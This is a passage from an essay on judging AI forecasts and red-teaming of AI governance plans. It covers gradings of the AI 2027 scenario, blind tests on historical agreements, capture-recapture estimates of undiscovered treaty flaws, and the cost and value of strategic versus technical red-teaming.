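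A later study also changed the baseline. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to its original estimate for the start of the year, which made progress look very slow. One of the scenario's authors, answering a critique in the newsletter Second Thoughts, said this low score came mostly from revising the estimated size of the speed-up, not how fast it was growing.

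Other gradings gave different answers. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) had judged the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and about a month late, while noting that they were the easiest to verify. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the scenario's authors regraded it in August. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the scenario.

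| Date | Who judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | An outside reader | About one month behind *AI 2027* |
| February 2026 | The scenario's authors | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| August 2026 | The scenario's authors | About 70–90% of the predicted pace |
| November 2026 | The AI Futures Project, using METR's estimate | AI-driven acceleration five months ahead |

The last verdict concerns one measure at one company, so it doesn't cancel the others. But a critic who called *AI 2027* too fast would have looked right in February and quite possibly wrong in November. The forecasters were surprised too, since less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this much acceleration below 4%.

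New evidence didn't produce agreement either. Everyone who wrote the November update thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi considered the same evidence and put the chance somewhat below 50%.

### What a forecasting score leaves out

Scoring predictions only on whether they come true favours vague ones. Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth making even if each is unlikely. A red team that predicts "serious difficulties with verification" will probably be right but will tell the plan's owners nothing useful. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is more useful because it restates Anthropic's broad prediction of powerful AI precisely enough for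 events to refute it, and says what should happen beforehand if the prediction is on course.

The claims that matter most may be impossible to grade in time. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that predictions about test scores and revenue are graded strictly, while nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. People can also agree on every measurable step and still disagree about the strategy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that forecasters may expect human-level AI to take longer because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise more slowly.

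Counting right and wrong predictions can hide an important mistake. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, and the essay's geopolitical argument depended partly on it, so the error matters more than the three-to-one tally suggests. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the standard later.

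A longer record is better evidence about a forecaster than one year's score. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario of the next five years that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as almost entirely right, though the scenario dated US limits on chip exports to 2024 instead of 2022 and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. That record is a reason to take his technical forecasts seriously, but a weaker reason to trust his view of what Chinese leaders would sign.

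The biggest gap is that nobody can score a plan's later steps unless someone carries out the earlier ones. Plan A describes governments as unlikely to adopt it, so probably nobody will ever score its prediction of how the slowdown would end.

### Blind tests on historical plans

Organisers can also test a red team on old plans whose outcomes are known. They remove the names and dates so that the team looks for flaws without knowing what happened. The torpedo experiment with premortem teams came close to this, because the experimenters knew which risks had surprised the people on the real project.

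The test would be fairer if the organisers gave the team pairs of similar agreements, one that failed and one that lasted, and asked which was which and why. A team could not score well just by objecting to everything. With 12 pairs, a team that guessed would get ten or more right only about 2% of the time. The organisers would also need to compare the team's reasons with historians' explanations, because a team can pick the right agreement for the wrong reason.

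The organisers would have to use obscure cases, because specialists and language models that have read about famous treaties would recognise them even without names. Whether a plan failed is also imperfect evidence of its quality, since a good plan can fail through bad luck and a flawed one can survive because nobody tests it. Success would show that a team can spot weaknesses in familiar kinds of agreement, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it can judge a treaty on superintelligence. There appears to be no published test of this kind for plans to govern AI.

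### Agreement between separate teams

A flaw that two teams find separately is more likely to be real than a flaw only one team finds, but both teams may make the same mistake. *AI 2027* overestimated how fast scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise, and so did respondents to a forecasting survey about 2025. The respondents expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo.

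Overlap between teams can also help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists mark a catch of fish, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a treaty, another finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 15 flaws, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the flaws too, then its 20 flaws are 40% of the total:

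total ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain undiscovered.

This assumes that the flaws on the second team's list were no easier for the first team to find than the others. The assumption fails when the teams think alike. If both consist of AI researchers who have read the same essays, they will notice the same problems with chips and overlook the same problems with trade law. Suppose the treaty still has 50 flaws but the lists now share 12. The estimate falls to 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 flaws between them, so the owners would conclude that only two remained when there were 27.

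The estimate can be too low even if the teams think differently, because some flaws are easier for everybody to spot. Suppose a treaty has 50 flaws, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the ten obvious ones and a 15% chance of finding each of the 40 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 15 flaws, nine of which the other team also finds (10 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.15²). The estimate is then 15 × 15 ÷ 9 = 25, half the true number.

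Mistaken findings, by contrast, make the estimate too high. In the first example, suppose five of the first team's flaws and three of the second's were not real, and none of these appeared on both lists. The correct estimate would then be 15 × 12 ÷ 6 = 30 instead of 50. The result also depends on who decides whether two differently worded objections describe the same flaw. If that person counted five matches instead of six, the original estimate would rise from 50 to 60.

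Software engineers have tested the method by comparing its estimates with the actual number of defects in a document. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) found that no version was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the estimates could be much too low. Two red teams are very few, so a plan's owners can reasonably treat the result as a rough minimum, provided somebody has first removed the mistaken findings. The method is most useful for showing a confident owner that the red teams have probably missed many flaws.

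### Why uptake is a poor guide to truth

When a plan's owners publish their changes, it is easy to see which criticisms they acted on, but owners accept small corrections much more readily than large ones. Plan A added a note to explain an employment figure after a complaint about it, but made no known change in response to Davidson's much more serious objection to the fail-safe. Ranking criticisms by the number of changes they produced would therefore put the complaint about the figure above Davidson's.

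A change made in response to a criticism is better evidence that the criticism was right if the strategy's owners made it because they checked a fact, as Anthropic did when METR questioned its account of how it had trained its models. If an argument persuades the owners of a treaty to change a clause, the change mainly shows that the argument was persuasive.

Uptake still matters, because a correct finding is useless if nobody acts on it. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that organisations track each finding, rank it by risk, repair the problem and verify that the repair hasn't created a new one. Without this, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Verifying a repair to a model means running another test, while verifying a repair to a treaty usually means asking the red team to attack the new clause.

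### Cost, speed and the size of the error

The two kinds of red-teaming can catch errors of very different sizes.

| | Technical red-teaming | Strategic red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for an automated test, high for teams of specialists | A few hours for a premortem, months for a detailed scenario |
| Speed | An attack can succeed or fail within minutes | Objections can arrive in hours, but the outcome may take years |
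| Checkability | Anyone with the same access can repeat an attack | Readers can check text and arithmetic now, but perhaps never the predictions about behaviour |
| Size of error caught | Usually a weakness in one model or its safeguards | Sometimes a false premise on which the whole plan depends |

Sceptics have good reasons to regard strategic findings as mostly opinion. Critics seldom learn whether they were right, and the procedures they use haven't been shown to make them more accurate. Forecasters with explicit models and years of practice can be badly surprised within three months. Critics of Plan A disagreed about whether it was too fast or too slow. A sceptic could fairly conclude that a company should spend its next million dollars on red-teaming its models, because it can find out whether that work achieved anything.

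The opposing argument is that correcting one premise can matter more than repairing thousands of models. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of transformative AI that used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would need. According to Scott Alexander's later review, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the forecast came close on the cost of computing and on companies' willingness to spend, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. The 30% figure came mainly from one paper about an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

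If a government had used the 30% figure to plan a licensing limit, it would have expected a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today to take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ in five years (10²⁶ ÷ 1.3⁵). With improvement of 200% a year, the model would take only about 4 × 10²³ (10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵). The planned limit would be about 65 times too high, so developers could train dangerous models far below it. Attacks on individual models would not correct the limit, however many were run.

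A critic writing as Nostalgebraist had warned that Cotra's elaborate model might depend on one or two numbers. His main example was Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and Alexander thinks he was wrong about that. But his secondary example, algorithmic progress, turned out to be decisive. Someone who judged only his main conclusion would have rejected his criticism and missed the most valuable part of it.

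Whether to act on a finding depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm acting on it would do if it's wrong, as well as on the size of the possible error. Suppose the choice is between making 100 repairs to models, which each prevent one unit of harm, and acting on a strategic finding that has a 20% chance of being right. If the finding is right, acting on it prevents 1,000 units. If acting on it when it's wrong causes 50 units of harm, through delay or a worse treaty, the expected benefit is 160 units (0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 50), compared with 100 for the repairs. If it causes 150 units, the expected benefit falls to 80, and the repairs are the better choice. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a critic can make any finding look important by predicting a larger disaster.

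The plan's owners can often improve their odds of being right before they change it. In Cotra's case, somebody could have measured algorithmic progress on harder tasks, which she had already said was the part she was least sure of. When no measurement is possible, the owners can ask whether the plan would work either way. In the dispute over timing, Zvi rejects both plans that need more time than a 2027 arrival of superintelligence would allow and plans that would fail if it arrived later.
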